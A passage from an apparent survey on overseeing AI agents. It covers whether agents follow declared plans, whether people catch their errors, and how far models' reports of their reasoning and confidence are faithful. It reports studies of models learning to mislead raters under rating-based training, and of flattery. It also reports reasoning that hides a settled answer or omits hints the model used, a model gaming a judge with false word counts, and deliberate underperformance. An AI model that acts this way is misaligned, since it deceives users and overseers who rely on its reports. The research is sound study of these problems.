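4. The agent asks for permission before it does anything irreversible, such as making a payment.
5. The agent gives its answer with a summary of how it got there.

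### What a plan reveals and what it hides

A plan shows how the agent has interpreted the request and what it intends to do. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) compared plans written by a small language model with human plans for the same web tasks. In one human plan, a step limits the search to Audi cars made between 1992 and 2015. The model's version filters for "model years before 2015 (i.e., 2014 and earlier)". A user who wanted the full range could see that the agent had dropped the lower limit and excluded 2015, and could correct the filter before the search began.

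A plan can also hide a misreading. One of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' tasks was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, compared with day tickets for four visits. An agent might propose to:

1. find the price of annual passes on the aquarium's website
2. find the price of day tickets for two adults and two children, aged five and two
3. multiply the day price by four and subtract the cost of the passes.

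The plan looks correct, but it omits two choices that affect the ticket price. The aquarium's prices vary by day, and Washington residents pay a different rate, so the agent has to choose a day and decide whether the family lives in the state. It may not discover either choice until it reaches the ticket page. In the study, it usually assumed that the family lived outside the state.

Plans also tend to be longer than they need to be, so a user may have to read several unimportant steps to find the one that matters. In Aghzal and colleagues' comparison, the model's plans averaged 5.5 steps and the human plans 3.0. The model's plans missed only 4% of the human steps, but 29% of the model's steps matched nothing in the human plans. Another language model did the matching.

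### Trusting a plan that looks right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether taking part in planning or execution helps people judge an agent. The study gave 248 people six everyday tasks in a simulated environment, with an agent that ran on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. Half of the participants could add, delete, split or reword steps in the agent's plan. Independently of this, half could check and correct each action during execution. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

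The agent's plan was correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three. For each plan, people answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. The table covers the group that could not change the plan or the actions.

| Task | Agent's plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
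| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of these people trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the correct ones. The clearest case is the currency task, in which the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions in a single step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always left one out. A tutorial had explained this rule, but someone who only checked that the plan covered the request would have found nothing wrong. He et al. suggest that the plans' clear, logical layout made them convincing. One participant mostly left the plans unchanged because they "looked fine".

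The researchers counted trust as well calibrated if people trusted a top-rated plan or distrusted any other. The table shows a weakness in this measure, which tests whether people can rate a plan but not whether they can predict its result. The flawed credit card plan usually led to the right result, so most people who trusted it to do so were correct. The trip plan was sound, but the agent then tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. The flawed plans were also all for tasks that pilot participants had rated as riskier, so the study can't separate the effect of a bad plan from the effect of higher stakes.

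Letting people edit the plans had mixed results. On the currency task, it raised the share of correct results from zero to between 10% and 13%, because a few people split the overloaded step. But people also damaged plans that were already correct, and on the alarm task correct results fell from around 90% to around 80%. Checking the actions helped most on the trip task, where it raised correct results from about 5% to 22%. Across all six tasks, the four groups got between 47% and 56% right, and the differences weren't significant. Neither kind of involvement improved people's judgement of when to trust the agent, and both made the work more demanding and left people less confident.

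### Following the agent's record

Some faults appear only after the agent starts, so a user who approved a plan may also need to follow the record of the agent's work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues examined how well people do this with Magentic-UI in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, people ran three tasks at the same time. Ten of the twelve completed attempts at the aquarium task gave a wrong answer. The agent's most common error, which it made six times, was to use an estimate when it failed to find the youth ticket price. Three people noticed this, but none of them got the right answer. Only two people realised that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington, one because the system prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching then.

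Participants found the log long and repetitive, and reading it didn't always help. One person ordering a pizza read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

The second study tested three shorter summaries of finished runs: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written explanation with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements followed by a list of the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people handled it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked explanation and 65% with the checklist. The checklist also took people the longest. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The flowchart may have encouraged this, since it showed little besides the process. But each summary came with different tasks, and the errors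 in some tasks may have been easier to find.

For the third study, the researchers added a checklist to the full record and linked each item to its evidence. Twelve new people each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong. They had the checklist for only four of the eight.

| | Record only | Record and checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught (out of 24) | 13 | 13 |
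| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The second row, calculated from the paper's averages, shows that the small gain in accuracy came entirely from people rejecting fewer right answers. With the checklist, they caught errors faster but didn't catch more of them, and they were more confident when they missed one. One likely reason is that the researchers based the checklist on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly believed it had met received a green tick. Zheng and colleagues' warning about marking topics as "covered" applies here too.

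### Whether agents follow their plans

Even a careful reader learns little from a plan if the agent then does something else. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured how often this happens. Their agents wrote a plan and then did the task using a generic method called ReAct, in which the model repeatedly thinks about what it has observed, takes one action and observes the result. The model could see the plan, but nothing forced it to follow the steps.

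The table gives the share of runs that kept to the plan's structure.

| Set of tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web (using websites) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena (using websites) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a narrower range of 22% to 45%, which leaves out WebArena and the lowest SWE-bench figure. All three models are smaller and have open weights, so the leading commercial agents may do better.

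A program checked whether each run had kept the plan's structure. It ignored parts of the plan that described no action, matched the remaining steps to what the agent did, and required every step to appear in the planned order. It allowed extra actions in between. For example, one plan was to take a mug from the countertop, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. The agent visited two countertops before it found the mug, and the run still passed. It would have failed if the agent had skipped the sink.

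Agents kept to long plans much less often than short ones. On the household tasks, Gemma kept to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% of those with six or seven, and none of the longer ones. DeepSeek's rate on WebArena fell less sharply, from 69% for four or five steps to 25% for more than ten. Part of this decline occurs because a plan counts as kept only if the agent completes every step in order. An agent that had an independent 80% chance of keeping each step would keep to a three-step plan 51% of the time and a ten-step plan only 11% of the time.

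The reliability of the percentages also depends on judgements that even people find difficult. Two people who checked 100 household runs agreed on 71% of them, with a kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The program's kappa with each of them was similar, at 0.31 and 0.34.

Departing from a plan can be sensible. In another household task, the agent's plan contained two alternatives, one for finding a tomato in the fridge and one for finding it on the countertop. The agent opened the fridge, then went to the countertop and took the tomato from there, so it had no reason to carry out the fridge alternative as well. Oota and colleagues acknowledge that plans with alternatives aren't directly comparable to a single ordered list.

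In software work, though, agents often skip steps that would have helped. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs by coding agents. The standard instructions were to find the bug, write a test that reproduces it, fix it and check the fix. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the test, while DeepSeek-V3 rarely did anything outside the plan but often left steps out or changed their order. Agents resolved more bugs in the runs where they followed the plan. Repeating the plan every five steps also reduced departures and raised success, which suggests that the link isn't only due to agents following the plan more easily on easy bugs. Agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. The plans came from the agents' instructions, so the results may differ for plans that an agent writes itself.

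### Building the plan into the program

A developer can make an agent keep to a plan's structure by writing that structure into the program that runs it. In Oota and colleagues' version, the model first declares which of four types of plan it wants to use. A simple routing program then passes the task to an executor, the part that carries out the plan, built for that type:

- The predefined executor works through a fixed list of steps and never changes it.
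- The sequential executor carries out one step, looks at the result and can then revise the remaining steps.
- The hierarchical executor divides the task into smaller goals and assigns them to separate workers.
- The search executor writes up to four rival plans, tries each from a fresh start and has a model choose the best attempt.

With DeepSeek on the household tasks, the generic method succeeded 48% of the time, the predefined executor 56%, the sequential one 63%, the hierarchical one 84% and the search one 92%. The search executor made several attempts, but this doesn't explain most of its lead, because three ordinary attempts with the same judge succeeded only 53% of the time.

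These results are less reassuring for someone approving a plan than they look. Only the predefined executor makes the agent follow the exact list the user read, and it improved least on the generic method. The sequential executor keeps the plan's structure but rewrites the steps the user approved. The search executor has to start from scratch for each plan, which is impossible once the agent has sent a real payment.

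Preserving a plan's structure doesn't guarantee that the plan gets finished. The hierarchical executor completed every planned step within the action limit in only 30% to 41% of household tasks. Plans that looked better also weren't much more likely to succeed. When a language model rated the household plans without seeing what happened next, its ratings had a correlation of at most 0.18 with success.

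### Testing whether a plan changes anything

An agent that does what its plan specifies might have done the same without it. Li, Ning and Kong (2026) show in *The Default Trap* that taking the plan away to see what changes can be a misleading test of whether the plan affects what the agent does. They gave customer-service agents pairs of plans that differed only in which of two pieces of information, A or B, to look up first, and also ran the same tasks without a plan.

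In 96 retail tasks, a model called GPT-5.6 Luna chose A 90.9% of the time with the A plan, 84.9% with no plan and 0.3% with the B plan. Removing the A plan made a difference of only 6 percentage points, which might suggest that the agent barely used it. But switching from the A plan to the B plan made a difference of nearly 91 points. The two results fit together as follows:

effect of switching plans = effect of removing plan A + (share choosing A with no plan − share choosing A with plan B)

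90.6 = 6.0 + 84.6

The agent was already inclined to choose A, so the A plan changed little. This inclination could depend on a detail as trivial as the order of a list. In a separate set of 20 retail tasks, when Luna had no plan, reversing the customer's list of orders cut the share of runs in which it chose A from 96.7% to zero. The effect of switching plans was 100 percentage points whichever way the list was arranged. Li and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how an agent responds to a changed plan, along with what it does by default and whether it completes the task.

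The switching test is also closer to what happens when a user edits a plan. It suggests that an agent told to check a different record first will usually do so. This is consistent with Oota and colleagues' results, because following one priority at the next decision is much easier than keeping ten steps in order. But having a plan didn't consistently make the agent more successful. Over 1,080 complete runs, the change in success rate with a plan ranged from a drop of 19 percentage points to a gain of 8, with no clear difference in the retail and airline tasks.

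### What approval covers and when to report a change

A user who approves a plan accepts the agent's stated interpretation of the task and the steps it listed, but hasn't agreed to choices the plan left open, such as which day's ticket price to use. Approval also doesn't guarantee a correct result. In He and colleagues' experiment, the agent produced a wrong result in 235 of the 717 cases where it had a top-rated plan, mostly because it entered a wrong value or failed to produce a valid action. Aghzal and colleagues, who tested newer but small models, also found that carrying out the steps was a bigger obstacle than planning them.

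Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect that asking the user about every small decision would be too much of a burden. A reasonable rule is for the agent to report a change to the plan if it could have affected the user's decision to approve it. The agent wouldn't need to report looking up the aquarium's day tickets before its annual passes. It would need to report using a website other than the official one, or replacing a missing ticket price with an estimate, which can change the answer. If the next action costs money or can't be undone, the agent should wait for new approval.

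Several Magentic-UI users wanted a revised plan to show clearly how it differed from the previous one. When the agent asked permission for an action, some also wanted to suggest an alternative instead of just accepting or rejecting it. In He and colleagues' study, people who noticed during execution that the plan lacked a step could not go back and add it. The researchers suggest showing the action the agent expects to take beside each step of the plan. In the currency task, users would then have seen a single transaction beside a step that needed two.

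Developers could also have a separate program watch for departures from the approved plan, so that users don't depend on the agent to notice and report them. Oota and colleagues' work on a checking program suggests that a general test of whether an agent is still following its plan would raise many disputed alarms, since even people often disagree about this. Narrower checks, such as flagging a payment or website that wasn't in the plan, should be more reliable.

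## Whether the messages match what the system believes

If an agent often departs from its declared plans, those plans are only weak evidence of what it will do. Questions, explanations and statements of confidence can likewise be weak evidence of what a system believes, because the system might have sent them even if it believed something else.

### When a message reveals a state

A message reveals a state if the system sends it more often in that state than in others, and if the person who receives it knows this. Suppose a user thinks an assistant is equally likely to be sure or unsure about a request. If the assistant asks a question 90% of the time when it is unsure and 10% of the time when it is sure, a question raises the chance that it is unsure to 90%:

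0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.90

If the second assistant asks 60% of the time when it is unsure and 50% of the time when it is sure, the same calculation gives a chance of 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%, that it is unsure when it asks. When the first assistant doesn't ask, the chance that it is unsure falls to 10%, compared with 44% for the second.

A user who mistakes the second assistant for the first will be 90% sure of something that has a 55% chance of being true. Teachers made a similar mistake with robots that never updated anything but seemed to be learning because their gaze looked attentive.

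With many robots, researchers can check these rates directly. The scouts stored their weights as numbers, so anyone could compare them with the routes the scouts proposed. A language model has no stored number labelled "unsure", so researchers have to infer its state. They can ask the model for a probability in a separate prompt, but the answer is another message that may not match what the model believes. They can train a probe, a small program that predicts something from the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it works), but a probe can find information that the model never uses. They can also alter the activations and see what changes, but this puts the model in a condition it wouldn't meet in ordinary use.

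### Whether a model can report its own state

A model can't send an accurate message about its state if it has no access to that state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a report to count as introspection:

- The report is accurate.
- It depends on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report.
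- This dependence is internal, so the model isn't just reading its own earlier output.
- The model has registered the state as its own before describing it.

A model can describe itself correctly without examining anything inside itself. For example, it may say that it is a transformer, the usual design for language models, because it learned to say so in training.

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested whether models could detect a planted "thought". He recorded the activations produced by a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added them to the model's activations. He told the model that this might happen and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models he tested, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings. These models are now more than a year old, and Lindsey thought the ability might improve.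 Even when a report was successful, he could verify only that the model had detected and named the concept. The model may have made up the rest, such as a remark that the thought felt unnaturally intense.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such successes may show only that a model can tell when something is unusual. They added trials that used only the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without changing its activations. Four open models often reported these trials as tampering, even when told to distinguish the two. A warning that something is unusual could still help a user, but it is much less informative than a report of what the model believes.

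A model may also fail to report information it contains. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations during one of nine sentences it read, then asked it which sentence that was. Early in the model's training, a probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of training, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. But when they made the change a few layers further into the same trained model, the model's accuracy fell to 37.7%. The result of one such test therefore doesn't show how well the model can report on itself in general.

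In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a mechanism that could produce this gap. In three small open models, one group of components influenced whether the model reported any change, and another helped select the location it reported. When the researchers reset the first group to its normal state, the models often reported no change even though the second group still supplied the location.

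The reports also depended on superficial details. When nothing had been altered, one of the models, Llama, correctly answered "none" 97% of the time if the possible locations were labelled with letters in alphabetical order, but only 13% of the time if they were labelled with digits in a shuffled order. A report of tampering from Llama would therefore have some value with the ordered letters but very little with the shuffled digits.

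Some states affect what a model does without appearing in its reports at all. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an injected "pain state" that changed a model's behaviour. A probe could detect it at the point where the model formed its answer, and the model could learn to name it without error. But when asked about its state, the model reported pain no more often than in matched control trials, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. (The name refers to a pattern of activations and doesn't show that the model felt anything.)

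The evidence is more encouraging for confidence, probably the state that matters most to someone checking an answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with an option not to answer. The models tended to decline the questions they had been least confident about. When the researchers strengthened the internal pattern associated with confidence in one model, the model declined fewer questions. It declined more when they weakened the pattern.

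The confidence the models stated in words also helped predict when they would decline. It separated right answers from wrong ones less accurately than the probabilities behind their answers did, and both measures missed some information a probe could find. So these models had a usable internal signal of how reliable their answers were, and their statements conveyed part of it.

### Whether written reasoning shows what drives an answer

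Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and a user may take this text as a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers can test whether the record is accurate by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours option A, and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. Young (2026) cites earlier results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, though both are now old models.

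At such rates, a model's mention of relying on a hint is useful to the user, but the lack of a mention tells them little. For example, if a model uses hints half the time, mentions 25% of those it uses and never claims to have used one it ignored, there is still a 43% chance that it used a hint when its reasoning mentions none. The earlier study, by Chen and colleagues, similarly concluded that reading a model's reasoning can flag unwanted behaviour but can't rule it out, according to the summary in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026).

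A model can also keep writing as if undecided after it has settled on an answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes to predict the final answers of two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, while they were still reasoning. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with over 90% confidence from the start, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. This pattern was common on questions that mainly required recall. On harder science questions, the probe's accuracy rose as the written reasoning progressed, at least for DeepSeek-R1.

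Some signs of doubt in the text were informative. On the easier questions, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered its answer in 3.3% of its reasoning steps in ordinary responses and 1.5% in responses where the probe was highly confident throughout. If a reader thinks a response is equally likely to be either kind, seeing one randomly chosen step reconsider the answer should raise the probability that the response is ordinary from 50% to about 69%. But the researchers found no consistent link between when a model reconsidered in writing and when its internal confidence shifted.

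Boppana and colleagues explain these results by comparing the models with people in conversation, who normally try to tell listeners what they need to know. Standard training rewards a reasoning model for its final answer. Its reasoning text tends to stay relevant because relevant text helps it reach that answer, but nothing rewards the model for revealing early on that it has already decided.

A model's written reasoning can still affect its answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted a mistake into a model's reasoning, such as changing a 2 to a 7, and made the model continue from there. The results for Gemma-2-9B, a small older model, were as follows.

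| Set of questions | Model's usual accuracy | Inserted mistakes that led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The three sets also used different kinds of mistake, but the pattern held when Jia and Mu kept the kind of mistake the same. On easy questions, the answer barely depended on the text, so a person who checked each step would learn little about where the answer came from. On hard questions, the text was more worth checking, but a mistake in it was also more likely to make the answer wrong. The test shows whether the text affects the answer, but not whether the text describes everything else that affects it.

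Newer models may do better. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 found that the model's written reasoning was "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". Such reasoning can help people predict what an agent will do next, even if it leaves out some of the agent's reasons.

### When training rewards convincing messages

A model with good access to its own state may still learn to send messages that hide that state. When developers train it on people's ratings, raters who can't tell whether an answer is right can only judge how right it seems. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues reported that such training made a model better at convincing people its answers were correct but no better at the tasks, and that people with limited time to check became more likely to approve wrong answers.

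Training a model on raters' preferences can make its messages uninformative without adding false statements about the task. Suppose a model sounds certain in 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. If right and wrong answers are equally common, an answer that sounds certain has a 75% chance of being right. If raters prefer certainty, training might make the model sound certain in 98% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. An answer that sounds certain would then have only a 52% chance of being right, and users who remembered the old model would trust such answers too much.

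A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), found a similar pattern when it compared a model before and after training on ratings. After training, the share of responses that received the top satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. On one of the benchmarks, the model also produced more of all four kinds of misleading language measured: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true statements chosen to give a false impression.

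Raters can also reward a model for agreeing with them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis by Sharma and colleagues in which people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering. A teacher who asks such a model whether it has understood a correction will probably get a yes even if it hasn't.

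### Training a model to confess

One remedy is to reward a model separately for honesty. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. After the model has answered, it writes a second message, called a confession, in which it states what a good answer should have achieved, whether its own answer did so, and where it was uncertain. A judge model scores the confession only for honesty. Admitting to a trick does not reduce the model's reward for the original answer.

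The researchers' main argument is that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to earn the second reward. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance. A model trained only to pass will learn the trick. In the confession, though, it can point to the trick, which is easy to describe and check. Even if a false confession would fool the judge half the time, a true one earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time.

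One experiment tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of exact lengths, and it learned to fool the judge by putting "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. As training went on, the judge got worse at spotting failures in the answers. The same judge also scored the confessions, but their accuracy still rose to nearly 100%.

In later tests on other kinds of bad behaviour, trained models were generally more likely to admit that the behaviour had made them fail an objective. They did worse in a test of deliberate underperformance. Most of the apparent failures in that test were borderline, because the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid a consequence.

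Confessions work less well for honest mistakes. The researchers found that a model was more likely to leave a failure out of its confession if it had been confused than if it had broken the rules intentionally. This limits the value of confessions to an ordinary user, because an assistant that has overlooked a delivery deadline may overlook it again when it confesses.

Because a confession follows a fixed structure, it may also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. In many of OpenAI's tests, a monitoring model that read confessions did worse than one that read the tested model's reasoning. However, many of those tests concerned the influence of hints, which confessions weren't designed to reveal. All these results come from judge models, so they don't show whether people would understand a confession or act on it.

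### Whether people read the messages correctly

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, used a puzzle to study both the person's and the AI system's sides of the exchange. The person sees the finished pattern and tells the system which pieces to place. The system sees 24 similar pieces but not the pattern, so an instruction such as "the pink spiral piece" may fit more than one of them.

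The researchers asked three OpenAI models, in a separate prompt, how likely each piece was to be the right one. GPT-4.1 placed the right piece 53% of the time, and its average stated confidence in the piece it placed was 55%. Its confidence was therefore about right on average, but it distinguished right placements from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. Vaguer instructions made the models much less certain. Adding look-alike pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but hardly changed the models' stated uncertainty, because they often became confident in the wrong look-alike. A rule for expressing doubt can't help in those cases, because the model's stated belief contains no doubt.

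The models also rarely expressed their uncertainty. When the puzzle was shown as an image, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification in 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 in 6.2% and GPT-5 in 16.7%. All three were more likely to hold off on placing a piece when their stated beliefs were more spread out, but they still acted on most of the turns where they were least certain.

GPT-5's questions gave some information about which turns were difficult. It asked questions in 22.3% of the turns where the system in the original recording had placed the wrong piece, and in 11.1% of those where that system had placed the right one. If half the turns were difficult, a turn with a question would have a 67% chance of being difficult, while a turn without one would still have a 47% chance. When the researchers described the puzzle in text instead, GPT-5 asked questions in 29.4% of the difficult turns and 26.5% of the others,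 so its questions gave almost no information about difficulty.

Poelitz and colleagues then showed 210 people recordings from the puzzle and asked what they would do after the system's latest message. Each person saw one of five versions. Only about 36% of the placements were right.

| What people saw | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
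| Original message and the system's board | 65% | 30% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with doubt added to about half of the wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with doubt added when the model's stated uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |

The original messages often just repeated the instruction. They didn't mention confidence, but people rated the system's apparent confidence at 86 out of 100 and couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones. People seem to have taken the lack of a question as a sign that the system knew which piece they meant, even though it hardly ever asked one. A precise description helped people catch these errors because they could compare it with the instruction. It didn't change how confident the system seemed, so they still had no better idea of how sure the system was.

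Expressions of doubt helped most when the researchers added them only to wrong placements, which they could do because they knew the right answers. The system had to rely on its own stated uncertainty, which on these turns was no better than chance at distinguishing right placements from wrong ones. About 69% of the placements it flagged were wrong, but so were about 64% of all placements. People still responded to the doubt, and their acceptance of the few right placements that the system flagged fell from 87% to 49%. Compared with the plain description, this version made the system seem much less confident, but the differences in how often people accepted right and wrong placements were not statistically significant. The experiment therefore showed no clear benefit from poorly aimed doubt, but it doesn't establish that such doubt leads to worse decisions.

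People therefore noticed expressions of doubt without any training, but could not tell how reliable each one was. Someone using the system live might learn this from experience, but these participants judged recordings, and their decisions did not affect what happened next.

### Informing people or managing them

A system that models what people think of it can use that model to correct their mistakes or to improve its image. Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, propose that an agent should deliberately influence how people perceive it. In their framework, the agent estimates a person's trust, expectations and comfort from cues such as facial expression and posture, and it pursues two rewards:

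R(e, p, a) = ⟨r_task(e, a), r_sat(e, p, a)⟩

Here e is the state of the task, p is the person's internal state and a is the agent's action. The first reward is for progress on the task, and the second is for the person's satisfaction. A robot that detects falling trust might slow down or explain its movements, giving up some speed to regain the person's trust.

Designers have reason to model an agent's influence on people because its behaviour affects them whether or not anyone plans for it. Tsoi and colleagues argue that if designers ignore this influence, an agent can manipulate people in ways nobody is tracking. Designers who include it in the model can set limits, for example on how fast the agent may change someone's trust. The research on training with ratings supports part of this argument, since models became more misleading without anyone giving them an explicit model of the user.

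The same research also gives the best reason to worry about the proposal, because it shows what can happen when a system learns to maximize satisfaction. Tsoi and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that can influence people for the better can use the same ability to manipulate them, a problem they call "influential inseparability". They propose safeguards, but only as future work.

A robot that asks revealing questions also chooses its messages for their effect on the person's beliefs, so influence alone can't be the objection. Habibian and colleagues' score rewards the robot when the person comes to believe that it is in its actual state. If a designer replaced the actual state in the score with the most flattering one, the same method would produce a robot that hides its ignorance. Yuan and Zhu's theory assumes that neither side deceives the other, so it doesn't cover this case.

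What the agent is rewarded for therefore matters. In Tsoi and colleagues' framework, the satisfaction reward may favour high trust, accurate expectations or pleasant surprise, depending on the setting, and these goals can conflict. Suppose a robot does 60% of its tasks correctly and its owner expects 40%. An explanation that raises the expectation to 60% makes it accurate and also increases trust. A robot rewarded for accuracy would stop there, while one rewarded for trust would try to raise the expectation further. One rewarded for pleasant surprise might do better to keep the expectation at 40%.

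Managing trust can also make honest signals useless. If a robot slows down whenever its owner looks worried, slowing down no longer shows that it has found something difficult. An owner who knew this would stop being reassured, so the tactic works best on people who don't know about it. A message meant to inform people should still inform them after they learn why the robot sent it.

Tsoi and colleagues haven't yet built such an agent. In a preliminary study, students were told to steer a four-legged robot either competently or incompetently. Observers who didn't know the instructions rated the robot's competence accordingly, with a correlation of 0.69. This shows that a robot's movements affect how people judge it, even when the operator is only pretending to be incompetent.

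Rewarding an agent for giving people accurate expectations about it would avoid much of the problem, but the designer would need to know the agent's real state to check them. If a robot stores its beliefs as numbers, the designer can look them up. For a language model, the designer would have to rely on probes and stated probabilities, and an agent trained against such unreliable measures could learn to score well on them without giving people accurate expectations.
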